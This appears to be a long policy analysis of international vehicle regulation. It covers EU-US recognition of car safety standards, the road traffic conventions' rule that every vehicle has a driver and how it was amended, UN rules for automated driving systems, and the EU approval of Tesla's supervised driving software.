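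The two sets of rules have kept moving apart. In July 2026, the United States was considering dropping its steering-wheel requirement for driverless cars just as the EU began to require a camera that watches the driver (Popa, *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*, 2026). In November, three committees of the European Parliament backed further safety requirements, including a system that detects children in the car, and the full Parliament was due to vote in December (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety*, 2026). Each new requirement on one side makes it harder to argue that the standards are equivalent.

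### The objection about pedestrians

Safety groups object most strongly to what recognition would mean for people outside the car. The EU has had rules since the mid-2000s on how the front of a car must protect a pedestrian it hits, and the United States had none when ETSC published its *Briefing on risks to the EU vehicle market and road safety* (2025). ETSC also noted that road deaths had fallen by 16% in the EU since 2013 and risen by 25% in the United States. It accepted that the American increase probably had several causes, so the trend is weak evidence about the effect of vehicle rules alone.

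The same briefing cites the Michigan study for the claim that EU models were 33% safer in common front and side crashes. That is roughly the estimate for American crashes. The estimated reduction in risk was about 20% in European crashes, which matter more for a decision about European roads. The briefing also leaves out rollovers, where the estimated risk was higher in EU cars, by 54% in the European crashes and 80% in the American ones.

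ETSC makes a more specific argument about pickups, citing Belgian research that found a pedestrian or cyclist hit by one has a 90% higher risk of serious injury and an almost 200% higher risk of death. These figures cover pickups in general, so they don't show how much of the danger comes from American rules and how much from the vehicle's size.

Europeans can already buy some of these trucks. Under Individual Vehicle Approval, a national authority can admit a single vehicle under looser requirements meant for special cases, such as cars adapted for disabled drivers. Dealers used it to import nearly 5,200 Ram pickups in 2024, according to *The car industry's interests are not always Europe's interests*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E). T&E's *EU cave in on vehicle trade rules will cost European lives* attributes 69% of the Ram approvals to German authorities and 30% to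 Dutch ones. That pattern fits the worry that importers seek out the authorities most willing to approve their products.

The Commission has proposed to tighten the procedure. General Motors, Ford and Stellantis complained through their trade group in December 2025 that the draft would reduce their access to Europe and contradict the joint statement. The US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, warned that the changes could endanger the trade deal (Vimal, 2026, *EU rules draw US automaker pushback*). The Commission replied that the changes didn't affect its commitment to work toward recognition.

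Supporters of recognition answer that safety rules can be disguised protectionism. The Brussels Report opinion article *A first step towards a more stable EU trade relationship* (2025) argues that recognition would stop the EU from shutting out American products by calling them unsafe, and would give European buyers more choice. This is a fair concern about some trade barriers, but it doesn't answer the objection about pedestrians, who have no say in which vehicles other people buy. T&E's director of cars, Lucien Mathieu, also told WardsAuto that Toyota's Hilux and Ford's Ranger already meet the EU's pedestrian standards, so the rules don't keep all pickups out.

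Recognition would also raise an enforcement problem. Self-certification works only if an authority can act against manufacturers afterwards. ETSC points out that the EU has no central authority for vehicle safety or crash investigation, and asks who would supervise the automated functions of cars admitted under American rules. As with the German woodworking machines, part of the protection comes from outside the product. If the EU accepted American certification, it would need its own way to find dangerous cars on European roads and get them fixed.

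## The road traffic conventions: the rule that every vehicle has a driver

The 1958 and 1998 Agreements cover how vehicles are built, while two other treaties, both called the Convention on Road Traffic, cover how people drive them. One was signed in Geneva in 1949 and the other in Vienna in 1968. The conventions let a Swiss driver take a Swiss car to Türkiye on a Swiss license, but the driver must follow Turkish traffic law there.

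The UN Treaty Collection's two pages titled *Convention on Road Traffic* list 103 parties to the 1949 convention and 91 to the 1968 convention. Many countries belong to both, but several large ones don't.

| Membership | Examples |
|---|---|
| Both conventions | France, Italy, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Only 1968 | Germany, Brazil, Saudi Arabia |
| Only 1949 | United States, Japan, Canada, Australia, India, Spain, Ireland |
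| Neither | Mainland China, Indonesia, Mexico |

UNECE's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, known as WP.1, is responsible for both conventions. Its counterpart for vehicle regulations is WP.29.

### What the conventions harmonize

Qanoon.om's *مرسوم سلطاني رقم ٢٠ / ٢٠٢٠* (2020), the decree approving Oman's decision to join the 1968 convention, includes the convention's text as it stood in 2006. Each country has to make its rules of the road "conform in substance" to the convention's. It can use its own wording, leave out rules for situations that never arise on its territory, and add rules of its own, as long as nothing in its law is incompatible with the convention. It doesn't have to penalize drivers who break the common rules.

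Most of these rules are basic. For example, drivers must obey traffic lights even when the lights seem to contradict another rule, but a police officer's directions override the lights. Drivers may not use a hand-held phone while the vehicle is moving. A related convention, also from 1968, standardizes the shapes, colors and symbols of road signs. It has 66 parties, according to *Vienna Conventions from 1968 are still at the core of automated driving*, an article by CLEPA, the European trade group for makers of car parts.

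The 1968 convention also requires mutual recognition. A country has to admit a visiting car if the car meets the convention's technical conditions and its driver meets the conditions for drivers. It also has to accept the car's foreign registration certificate as initial evidence that the car complies. This duty covers only visits, and a country can stop treating a car as visiting after a year. If a visiting driver causes an accident or commits a serious offense, the host country can ask the car's home country who owns the car.

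The host country recognizes the driver's competence. Germany accepts that a Turkish license shows its holder can drive, but the holder still has to obey German law on German roads. This works because a competent driver can reasonably be expected to adapt to unfamiliar rules.

### Differences that remain

The convention lets each country choose which side of the road to use. It requires only that the country use the same side on all its roads, except those that mainly carry traffic between two other countries. It defines the "direction of traffic" by reference to national law, and its rules on overtaking and lane position use that definition. The same text therefore works in Britain, where drivers keep left, and in France, where they keep right.

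Rules on turning at a red light also differ. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right on red after stopping, unless a sign forbids it. New York City forbids the turn unless a sign allows it. Most European countries also forbid it unless a sign or a separate arrow allows it. Speed limits vary too. France limits cars on its motorways to 130 km/h, while Germany has no general limit on its autobahns.

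Rules can change within a country, as New York shows. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, made the same point to a UN working party on automated vehicles in 2021. The record of that meeting accompanies DfT's *UN R157* (2021), a presentation by the British Department for Transport.

### How reservations work

A country that joins the 1968 convention can make a reservation, which is a declaration that it accepts the treaty except for certain provisions. The 1958 Agreement doesn't allow this for its regulations. The UN Treaty Collection lists many reservations to the convention:

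- Germany reserved the right not to set speed limits on certain categories of roads.
- Finland reserved the right to let cyclists and moped riders overtake cars on the right.
- Sweden requires lights even in daylight.
- Brazil makes drivers from countries that drive on the left pass a road test before they can drive there.

Brazil's reservation limits recognition itself, because it treats competence on the left side of the road as insufficient evidence of competence on the right.

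Countries can also reject parts of later amendments. In 1993, Denmark, Norway and Sweden rejected a new rule that drivers joining a motorway must give way to those already on it. Norway preferred what it called the "zip-fastener" principle, under which cars take turns.

About 20 parties, including Russia, Thailand and Türkiye, also rejected Article 52, which lets one country take another to the International Court of Justice over the meaning of the convention. Governments therefore have considerable freedom to interpret the text.

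These exceptions make the rules less uniform, but they probably brought in countries that would otherwise have stayed out. They add fairly little difficulty for visiting drivers, who have to learn the local rules anyway.

### A driver in control at all times

Article 8 of the 1968 convention begins: "Every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver." Article 1 defines a driver as "any person who drives" a vehicle or guides animals on a road. The driver must be physically and mentally fit, have the knowledge and skill to drive, and "at all times be able to control his vehicle". The 1949 convention also requires every vehicle to have a driver.

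The drafters thought carefully about who might be on the road, and even included an article recommending that flocks and herds be divided into sections so that traffic can pass. But in 1968 they had no reason to say what should happen if nobody was driving, and their definition of a driver assumes a person.

Driver assistance systems raised the first difficulty, well before driverless cars. If a car braked by itself because the driver had missed an obstacle, it was unclear whether the driver was still in control "at all times". By 2013, people were asking whether the convention was compatible with such systems, as the international carmakers' association OICA noted in *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013). WP.29, itself a UN body, was writing regulations for systems that a UN traffic treaty might forbid. GlobalAutoRegs lists a July 2012 proposal to remove the inconsistencies.

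Norway didn't have this problem because it had made a reservation to the paragraph on control, though it had accepted the paragraph that requires a driver.

### The 2016 amendment: systems that assist the driver

Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and Italy submitted a proposal to WP.1 in January 2014, and the resulting amendment took effect in March 2016. It added a paragraph to Article 8 about systems that influence how a vehicle is driven. Such a system now satisfies the rule on control if it meets either of two conditions:

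- It complies with international vehicle regulations on how it is built, fitted and used, such as the UN regulations under the 1958 Agreement.
- The driver can override it or switch it off.

The first condition covers systems that the driver can't always override, if they comply with the international regulations. The second lets a country permit a new system before WP.29 has written a regulation for it.

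The amendment did not change the opening sentence of Article 8, so a vehicle still needed a driver. A car could steer and brake on its own for long stretches with a person behind the wheel, but a taxi with nobody in it still conflicted with the rule, at least for governments that read "driver" to mean a human in or near the vehicle.

### Article 34 bis: automated driving

Belgium and Sweden raised the question of the driver's role in more automated vehicles in a paper for WP.1 in early 2015. WP.1 adopted the text of a new article, 34 bis, in September 2020, according to an explanatory memorandum by the UK government (2021). The article took effect on July 14, 2022, according to the entry *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

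Article 34 bis keeps the requirement for a driver but treats it as satisfied while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that meets two conditions (UNECE, 2021). The system must comply with the country's technical regulations and any international vehicle rules that apply, and also with the country's law on operating such vehicles. The 2016 amendment also set two conditions, but meeting either one was enough.

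The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021) also adds two definitions. It defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that exercises "dynamic control" of a vehicle on a sustained basis. Dynamic control includes steering, changing speed, watching the road, responding to events and planning maneuvers. A system that only keeps the car in its lane while a person watches the road therefore doesn't qualify.

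The article doesn't set a safety standard of its own. It also doesn't make the software, its developer or the vehicle's owner the legal driver, so countries have to decide in their own laws who pays the fine when a driverless car speeds.

Article 34 bis also has effect only in the country whose rules the car meets. A driverless car that complies with German law satisfies the convention's driver requirement in Germany, but France doesn't have to admit it and can apply its own technical regulations and its own law on operation. If the same car had a licensed driver, France would normally have to let it in.

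### Who the amendments bind

Silence counts as consent to an amendment to the 1968 convention, as it does under the 1958 Agreement. The parties have 12 months to respond to a proposal. Article 34 bis would have failed if more than a third of them had rejected it or asked for a conference, according to Tractatenblad's *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021), a notice in the Dutch treaty gazette. Any country that did either would not have been bound by the amendment even if it passed.

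Finland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands wrote that they accepted Article 34 bis, though they didn't have to. In 2023 the UN circulated changes to the rules on vehicle lights. They passed because no party rejected them within the 12-month limit, as the United Nations' *Acceptance of Amendments to Articles 25 bis and 32* (2024) records.

Neither amendment changed the 1949 convention. In 2015 and 2016, governments proposed changes to its article on drivers, but the UN Treaty Collection lists no acceptance of them. Proposals from the 1960s to amend the convention also failed, because they did not meet its conditions for amendment. Countries that belong to both conventions, such as France and Sweden, are therefore still bound by the old driver rule in their relations with countries that joined only the 1949 convention.

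### Why other countries could move differently

Even unamended, the driver rule evidently didn't stop every country bound by it from allowing vehicles without human drivers. The United States has belonged to the 1949 convention since 1950, and the convention still requires a driver. But Waymo opened a taxi service without human drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020, two years before Article 34 bis took effect.

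The UK government argued that both conventions were already flexible enough to allow the safe use of automated vehicles, and that Article 34 bis only clarified one way to comply. On this reading, a government could, for instance, count a remote operator as the driver. On a stricter reading, the driver has to be a person who can take the controls at any moment, so a driverless taxi would break the rule even if someone were watching it from an office. The UK also reported no pressure from parties to the 1949 convention to change its text.

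Neither convention binds mainland China, so it could permit driverless cars without reinterpreting an international rule or waiting for other governments to amend one. In the EU, 23 member states are parties to the 1968 convention, but Cyprus, Ireland, Malta and Spain are not, so Article 34 bis gives those four no direct permission.

Treaty membership can explain only part of the difference in timing. The United States and China also had companies with the money and the technology to run driverless taxis, which most parties to the 1968 convention lacked.

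### Ten years to change an assumption

Article 34 bis took effect ten years after the 2012 proposal. Some of that delay was probably useful, because few governments in 2012 had seen a driverless car on a public road, and an early amendment might have fitted the technology badly. Governments could also read the old text flexibly, so the delay mainly held back those that took the word "driver" literally.

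It still took a long time to settle a question that the drafters had never meant to decide. They let countries choose the side of the road because they knew that countries differed, but they made no allowance for different kinds of driver because all drivers were human. Laws about advice, teaching or medical care that AI systems now have to follow could easily contain similar unstated assumptions. Legislators can avoid some of this trouble by stating who must comply when software does the work.

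### Work on a new legal instrument

WP.1 has also issued non-binding guidance. UNECE's *Resolution on the deployment of highly and fully automated vehicles* (2018) made recommendations to the parties to both conventions. Another resolution, in September 2022, dealt with what people may do instead of driving while an automated system is in control. CLEPA's *United Nations Automated Vehicles group adopts new road traffic rules* reports that this resolution also covers how the system should ask a person to take over, including giving enough warning.

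A group of experts under WP.1 has been working on a new legal instrument for automated vehicles in traffic. Under UNECE's *Programme of work of the Group of Experts* (2022), the group was to identify safety problems that an international instrument could address, recommend what type of instrument to use, and draft a first set of provisions for vehicles "in international traffic" by May 2023. The program allowed these dates to slip, and they did. The group had another session scheduled for December 9, 2025, according to UNECE's *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025), and there is no public sign that it has since agreed on a text. WP.29 has moved faster on rules for the vehicles themselves, which it approved in June 2026.

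A new instrument could cover countries that belong only to the 1949 convention, and it could allow driverless cars to cross borders. The second task is harder. A driving license works abroad because the host country can leave it to the driver to learn the local rules. An automated system can apply only the rules that its developer has built in or trained it on, so the host country needs some evidence that those include its own traffic rules. At the 2021 meeting on automated vehicles, officials asked whether an approval authority in one country would know enough about the details of another country's traffic law.

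## The UN rules for automated driving: one safety standard, many traffic codes

An automated lane keeping system steers, accelerates and brakes on a motorway without help from the driver. Under the 1958 Agreement, when one country's authority approves such a system to UN Regulation No. 157, every other country that applies the regulation must accept the approval. The system must also obey the traffic law of each country it drives in, which is difficult for a foreign authority to judge. Officials recognized this difficulty in 2021, but GRVA, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles, did not adopt a procedure for it until September 2026.

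### Automated lane keeping

Regulation No. 157 took effect on January 22, 2021, and United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it. The early text covered only passenger cars at up to 60 km/h, so the system it regulated was useful mainly in traffic jams. According to GlobalAutoRegs, WP.29 raised the limit to 130 km/h in June 2022 and added rules on changing lanes. The revised text, United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), took effect in January 2023 and also covers vans, trucks and buses.

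The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver switches it on and can override it at any time. When it reaches a situation it can't handle, such as roadworks or a motorway exit, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it must stop the car as safely as it can. A system may drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself during such a stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

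While active, the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Most of the regulation's technical detail defines "preventable".

### When another car cuts in

Suppose a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. If the gap is large enough, the system has to avoid a collision. The regulation expresses the gap as a time to collision (*TTC*), the number of seconds until impact if neither car changes speed. The system has to avoid the crash whenever

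*TTC* > *v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here *v* is the difference in speed in meters per second, 6 is a braking rate in meters per second squared, and 0.35 is a delay in seconds. The measurement starts when the other car's front wheel is 30 centimeters over the lane marking.

If the automated car is traveling at 100 km/h and the other car at 64 km/h, the difference is 36 km/h, or 10 meters per second. The formula gives 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which is a gap of 11.8 meters. The cars get 3.5 meters closer during the delay and another 8.3 meters while the automated car brakes to the other car's speed. At twice the speed difference, the gap would have to be about 40 meters, because the braking part grows with the square of the difference.

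The duty applies only if the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In a tighter cut-in, the system may fail to avoid the crash, but it must not switch itself off or unreasonably change how it responds.

### The competent and careful driver

An annex to the regulation gives guidance on which crashes count as preventable. It compares the system with a simulated "competent and careful" human driver and offers two models of how that driver would react.

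In one model, the driver can only brake. Cars normally drift up to 37.5 centimeters from the middle of their lane, so the driver doesn't react until the other car has moved further than that. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk, 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g (about 7.6 meters per second squared). In the example above, the cars would get 11.5 meters closer before this driver began to brake. However, the model's timing starts when the other car leaves its usual path, earlier than the point used in the formula.

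The driver in the other model also needs 0.75 seconds to react but anticipates trouble and starts braking gently while the risk is still developing. Braking is at most 4 meters per second squared at first and rises to 6 if the danger becomes acute. The software for this model is public, so anyone can run a cut-in through it.

The two drivers won't always produce the same answer, because one brakes harder and the other brakes earlier. Two authorities could therefore disagree about whether a system should have avoided a particular crash, but both could repeat the calculation in dispute. The physics is the same in every country, so this part of the regulation can work much like the headlamp test.

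### Obeying each country's traffic law

The regulation also requires the system to comply with the traffic rules "in the country of operation". It sets a common rule for some behavior and leaves the rest to national law:

| Situation | Common rule | National rule |
|---|---|---|
| Following another car | Up to 60 km/h, a set distance for each speed (26.7 meters at 60 km/h) | Above 60 km/h, the country's own minimum distance |
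| Changing lanes | No forcing an approaching car to brake harder than 3 meters per second squared, unless national rules are more specific | How long to signal before moving over |
| Letting an emergency vehicle through | Keep a sufficient distance from others, then return to the lane | Whether cars must move aside to form a corridor |
| After a collision | Ask the driver to take over | Whether the car must stop |

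The drafters handled speed limits differently, by writing one formula that takes the local limit as an input. Before changing lanes, the system must assume that a car it can't yet detect is at the edge of its sensors' range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. The assumed speed is therefore 130 km/h on a road with a 100 km/h limit and 160 km/h on a French motorway with a 130 km/h limit.

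Countries could apply this idea to chatbot rules. Those that disagree about when a child becomes an adult could still agree on how a chatbot should treat minors, with each country's age limit as an input. This wouldn't help countries that disagree about how chatbots should treat minors.

### One authority approves, another country's law applies

Suppose a carmaker applies to the Dutch authority for approval of a system that will drive in the Netherlands, Germany and Spain. The application has to describe the system's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions it is meant to work in, including the countries. The carmaker can leave out any country whose rules the system can't follow.

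The approval papers include a form listing 56 countries. It shows where the manufacturer "has declared" that someone has assessed the system against local traffic rules, with a space for restrictions. The Dutch authority must check the manufacturer's arguments through spot checks and tests. But the form records only the manufacturer's declaration, and the Dutch authority has no special knowledge of Spanish traffic law.

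Spain is in a weaker position than New Zealand was with the Dutch-approved headlamp. New Zealand and the Netherlands could test the headlamp against the same text, but for the lane keeping system, the Dutch authority has to judge whether the car complies with a law that Spain wrote and that Spanish police and courts interpret. If the authority judges wrongly, Spain may find out only when the cars are already on its roads.

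### Germany's proposal and the industry's objection

Germany's proposal would have required the granting authority, before issuing an approval, to inform its counterparts in every country where the system was meant to operate and supply evidence that the system could follow their traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs describes this as "reinstating" an obligation, so a similar duty had evidently existed before.

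The case for giving notice is strong because the Spanish authority is far more likely than the Dutch one to spot that a carmaker has misread a Spanish rule, and correcting the mistake is cheaper before the cars go on sale. After that, Spain would have to rely on the agreement's procedure for faulty products, which gives the granting authority months to fix the problem.

A formal proposal followed in April 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it would have required manufacturers, before applying, to name a contact point, say which authority they expected to use and briefly describe the system. The granting authority would then have had to notify the other countries at least 30 days before approving the system.

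The carmakers' association OICA and the parts makers' group CLEPA objected in May. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they did not support "mandatory pre-announcement" but were willing to share safety documents and lists of the countries whose rules the system met during the approval process. Carmakers have reason to resist early notice because it can reveal a product before its launch. They may also fear that a 30-day comment period would in practice become a second approval in every country, which would defeat the purpose of the 1958 Agreement.

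### The consultation procedure

In July, OICA and CLEPA submitted a text of their own that included the 30 days' notice. Experts on Regulation No. 157 amended it, and GRVA adopted the result at its meeting of September 14–18, 2026. GlobalAutoRegs summarizes the July version, which works like this:

1. A manufacturer whose system can be active in several countries explains how it identified the traffic rules of each one and what tests it ran for each. It also provides contact details.
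2. The granting authority informs and consults the receiving authorities at least 30 days before it grants the approval.
3. The receiving authorities have 30 days to comment on how the granting authority is interpreting the regulation.
4. If they can't agree, they use the procedures in Schedule 6 and Article 10 of the 1958 Agreement.
5. GRVA reviews these provisions periodically and can propose changes.

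WP.29 is due to discuss the text in March 2027, and the parties are due to vote on it then. The summary of the July text doesn't include the April proposal's requirement that manufacturers give notice before applying. The compromise seems to have been that the industry accepted notice before approval, while other countries would learn about a new system later than under the April proposal.

The procedure lets Spain object but gives it no veto. It is also poorly suited to disputes about traffic law. The expert group under Schedule 6 can interpret Regulation No. 157 but has no special authority to interpret Spanish law. Arbitration under Article 10 would rarely settle such disputes either, because the EU and many other parties have opted out of it.

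Thirty days may also be too short for a small authority to review a long technical file in a foreign language. Even so, a simple check of the manufacturer's list of rules could catch the most basic mistakes, such as a missing rule or an outdated following distance.

Receiving authorities also need to know about incidents that happen after approval. A separate proposal from April 2026 would have manufacturers report critical incidents to the granting authority, which would upload the reports in English to a shared database within 14 days. GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal as under formal review. Without this kind of sharing, the Dutch authority could learn about a crash in Spain and a near miss in Germany while the German authority knew only about the near miss.

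### The two instruments of June 2026

WP.29 had planned since 2023 to write rules for automated driving in general, not just for the fairly narrow task of lane keeping on motorways. It wanted the rules to work both for countries that use type approval and for those that use self-certification. It therefore drafted two instruments together, UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 Agreement and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under the 1998 Agreement. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Canada's representative told WP.29 the idea was to adopt the same technical requirements under both. The drafting group held 35 meetings in the last two years, 24 of them entirely online.

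The 12 parties that voted for the global regulation on June 24, 2026 were the United States, China, the EU, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, Türkiye and the United Kingdom.

WP.29 adopted Regulation No. 185 at the same session. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the new rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but the formal UN notification gives governments until the end of January 2027 to object. Regulation No. 185 will take effect then unless too many governments object.

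Regulation No. 185 covers cars, vans, trucks, buses and some light four-wheeled vehicles, including ones with no driver controls. Older regulations were written for vehicles with driver controls, so WP.29 also amended about 90 of them. Regulation No. 157 still applies to lane keeping systems, though according to GlobalAutoRegs, a supplement prepared for the same session would exempt any system already approved under No. 185.

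### From a test to a safety case

Under both new instruments, the manufacturer has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. It needs several kinds of evidence:

- A safety management system: the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks, from design until the last vehicle leaves the road. Auditors check these procedures.
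- Tests in simulation, on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer also has to show that its simulations are realistic enough to trust.
- A safety case: a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use.
- Monitoring after sale, with reports to the authorities and a device in each vehicle that records safety-relevant data.

Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Regulation No. 157 could use a formula for cut-ins because a limited number of situations arise on a motorway. A driverless taxi in a city may meet a child chasing a ball, a police officer directing traffic and a double-parked van within a few minutes. Nobody could write a formula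 for every case, and a manufacturer might train its system to pass a fixed set of tests without making it safe in other situations.

The drawback is that approvals depend much more on judgment, and the regulation's text makes that judgment harder. In September 2026, the UK identified requirements in No. 185 with no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement (document listed by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

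Some basic terms are also still under discussion. A group called Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animal behavior among the things a system should handle. Some experts asked whether the new definition would require cars to respond to insects, and they agreed to return to the proposal after the vote.

Officials are trying to keep interpretations consistent through a long guidance document covering both instruments. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), some governments wanted to finish it early, while others worried that rushing would disrupt their national consultations. WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027. A separate workshop, which first met on October 15, 2026, lets authorities compare how they apply the rules. These measures should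 help, but they can't ensure that all authorities apply the rules equally strictly.

### Traffic rules under Regulation No. 185

UN News reports that manufacturers have to demonstrate "compliance with traffic rules" in simulation, on test tracks and in real traffic. This requirement is wider than it was for motorway systems, because many more local rules apply in cities, such as those on turning right at a red light.

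The safety standard may also vary somewhat between countries. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) says that manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept of a competent and careful driver, "accounting for national specificities". They may compare the system with a model driver or assess its behavior another way. A careful driver has to expect much faster traffic from behind on a German autobahn without a speed limit than on a Norwegian road. The guidance is sensible, but it means that safety and traffic law don't separate as neatly as the cut-in formula suggests, so an authority approving a system's safety sometimes has to consider local driving habits too.

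Regulation No. 185 evidently also covers relations between authorities. At a meeting in January 2026, Germany wanted to see Regulation No. 185's finalized "corresponding text" before further developing its own proposal for Regulation No. 157. Switzerland asked whether the new regulation's requirements on authorities' competence would also apply to receiving authorities. The UK replied that they would apply only to granting authorities, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records.

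That answer makes it easier for a country to take part, since it can accept foreign approvals without hiring specialists in automated driving. But without that expertise, the receiving authority may not be able to tell from a safety case whether the car will follow its traffic law. The granting authority can assess the safety case but may not know the other country's traffic law. Consultation works best if the two share their knowledge, which takes more than a notice sent 30 days in advance.

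The authorities have also not settled how far to accept one another's audits. Mutual recognition of safety management systems is on the work list for the next phase, which is due to begin in The Hague on December 7, 2026, and produce proposals by January 2029. Manufacturers have raised a similar problem with existing cybersecurity rules. In September, OICA, CLEPA and the trailer makers' group CLCCR opposed a plan to have the same authority certify a company's management system and approve its vehicles. They argued that a company using several authorities would then need two or three certificates for one management system.

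### What remains national

The global regulation doesn't require the countries that support it to adopt identical rules. In January 2026, China's representative said that its national regulation was based on the global draft but had "additional and more detailed provisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that China has incorporated 23 global technical regulations into its national standards, modifying some of them.

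Because the European and Chinese rules share common text, a manufacturer that prepares a safety case for Europe should be able to reuse much of it in China, but it will also have to satisfy the extra Chinese provisions. A European approval under Regulation No. 185 doesn't give the manufacturer access to the Chinese market, because China isn't a party to the 1958 Agreement and doesn't have to accept the approval.

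The United States is at an earlier stage. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked the public whether the draft global regulation was feasible, whether it conflicted with American safety standards and how it might affect innovation. On July 31, about five weeks after the vote, NHTSA opened a consultation on updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving. Comments are due by July 31, 2027. The proposed topics include safety management systems, safety cases and "Adherence to Multi-Jurisdictional Laws". American traffic rules vary by state and city, so even a company that operates only in the United States can face many traffic codes. Guidance could help it organize its work, but NHTSA could enforce a standard only through a binding rule.

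The EU already had its own law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets out how authorities approve automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. CCAM's *Interpretation of EU Regulation on the Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems* calls it the first legislation of its kind in the world. The KBA, Germany's approval authority, explains in *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function* that it can issue EU approvals for vehicles made in small series. The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its safety management system.

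This law is hard to apply for the same basic reason as Regulation No. 185, which is that authorities must judge a company's processes and arguments. The Commission published a report with six appendixes to interpret the law's more innovative parts. If EU authorities needed that much help to interpret a law they share, countries with less in common will probably need more. An advantage of Regulation No. 185 is that an approval under it will also count in countries outside the EU that apply it.

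### Software that changes after approval

A carmaker can send new software overnight to every car it has sold, and this may change how the cars drive, whereas an approved headlamp stays the same until it breaks. UN Regulation No. 156 addresses such updates by requiring the manufacturer to have an approved process for managing them. The process must identify which updates affect something that an authority has approved.

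A manufacturer needs approval under Regulation No. 156 before its lane keeping system can receive updates. It also has to assign an identification number to the software that matters for the approval and, if the number isn't stored on the vehicle, declare the software versions to the authority. An inspector can then use this information to find out whether a car is running approved software, but not whether the software drives well.

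As with the headlamp, the manufacturer has to tell the granting authority about every change to the approved system. If the change is unlikely to have appreciable adverse effects, the authority can just update the paperwork. Otherwise, it may require further tests or a new approval. The authority then informs the other countries that apply the regulation. The manufacturer can also hold separate approvals for the software on new cars and the software on cars already on the road, which is useful when the hardware or the rules have changed.

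Suppose Spain increases its minimum following distance on motorways. The lane keeping system was legal in Spain when the Dutch authority approved it, but now it isn't, even though its software hasn't changed. The manufacturer has to write an update, and the Dutch authority has to decide how closely to examine it. Spain can change its traffic law on its own, but it depends on a foreign company and a foreign authority to make the cars follow it.

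This procedure works best when engineers can point to the part of the software that changed. That is harder with "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from recognizing objects to deciding how to drive. Japan told the UN drafting group in October 2026 that such systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, but that their decisions can be difficult to explain or reproduce. Retraining a model to keep a longer distance in Spain might also affect how it merges in Germany, so the manufacturer would have to test for side effects well beyond the behavior it meant to change.

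The same month, the Netherlands proposed instead to audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes to its AI models. One stated advantage is that authorities wouldn't have to reapprove every model update. Manufacturers could then fix mistakes faster, including those about local traffic rules. But a receiving country would be accepting software that no authority had examined, relying on another country's audit of the company that wrote it.

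## Tesla's supervised driving software in the European Union

On April 10, 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" software for use in the Netherlands. This was the software's first approval in Europe, according to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026). The software steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at junctions, in cities and on motorways. Despite its name, it is a driver assistance system. RDW says drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and be able to take over immediately, and they remain responsible.

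European governments spent much of the year arguing about how far above the speed limit the software should be able to drive. One might have expected other countries to accept this approval more easily than approval of a car that drives alone, because the driver also has to know the local traffic law.

### Article 39: approving a product that breaks the rules

UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that help the driver with steering and speed at the same time. Countries that apply it would normally have to accept a Dutch approval. But Tesla's software doesn't meet all of its requirements, so the company also needed an exemption under Article 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the EU's main law on vehicle approvals. Article 39 resembles the 1958 Agreement's procedure for new technology:

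1. The manufacturer applies to one national authority. It explains why its product conflicts with existing rules and presents test results showing at least equivalent safety and environmental protection.
2. The authority can grant a provisional approval, which is valid only in its own country. It must send the file to the European Commission and the other member states without delay.
3. Other member states may accept the provisional approval on their own territory. They only have to tell the granting authority in writing.
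4. The member states vote in a committee on whether the Commission should authorize the approval for the whole EU.
5. If the Commission authorizes it, the approval lasts at least 36 months. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later.

Ford had already used Article 39 for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

The vote in step 4 needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A country's population therefore matters a great deal, unlike in votes under the 1958 Agreement. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population, so they would need only a few small countries to join them to block an approval.

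The Danish road authority said that a refusal would also require countries to withdraw national approvals based on the Dutch one, as Claims Journal (2026) reported in June. They could still register cars built under the provisional approval before it ended.

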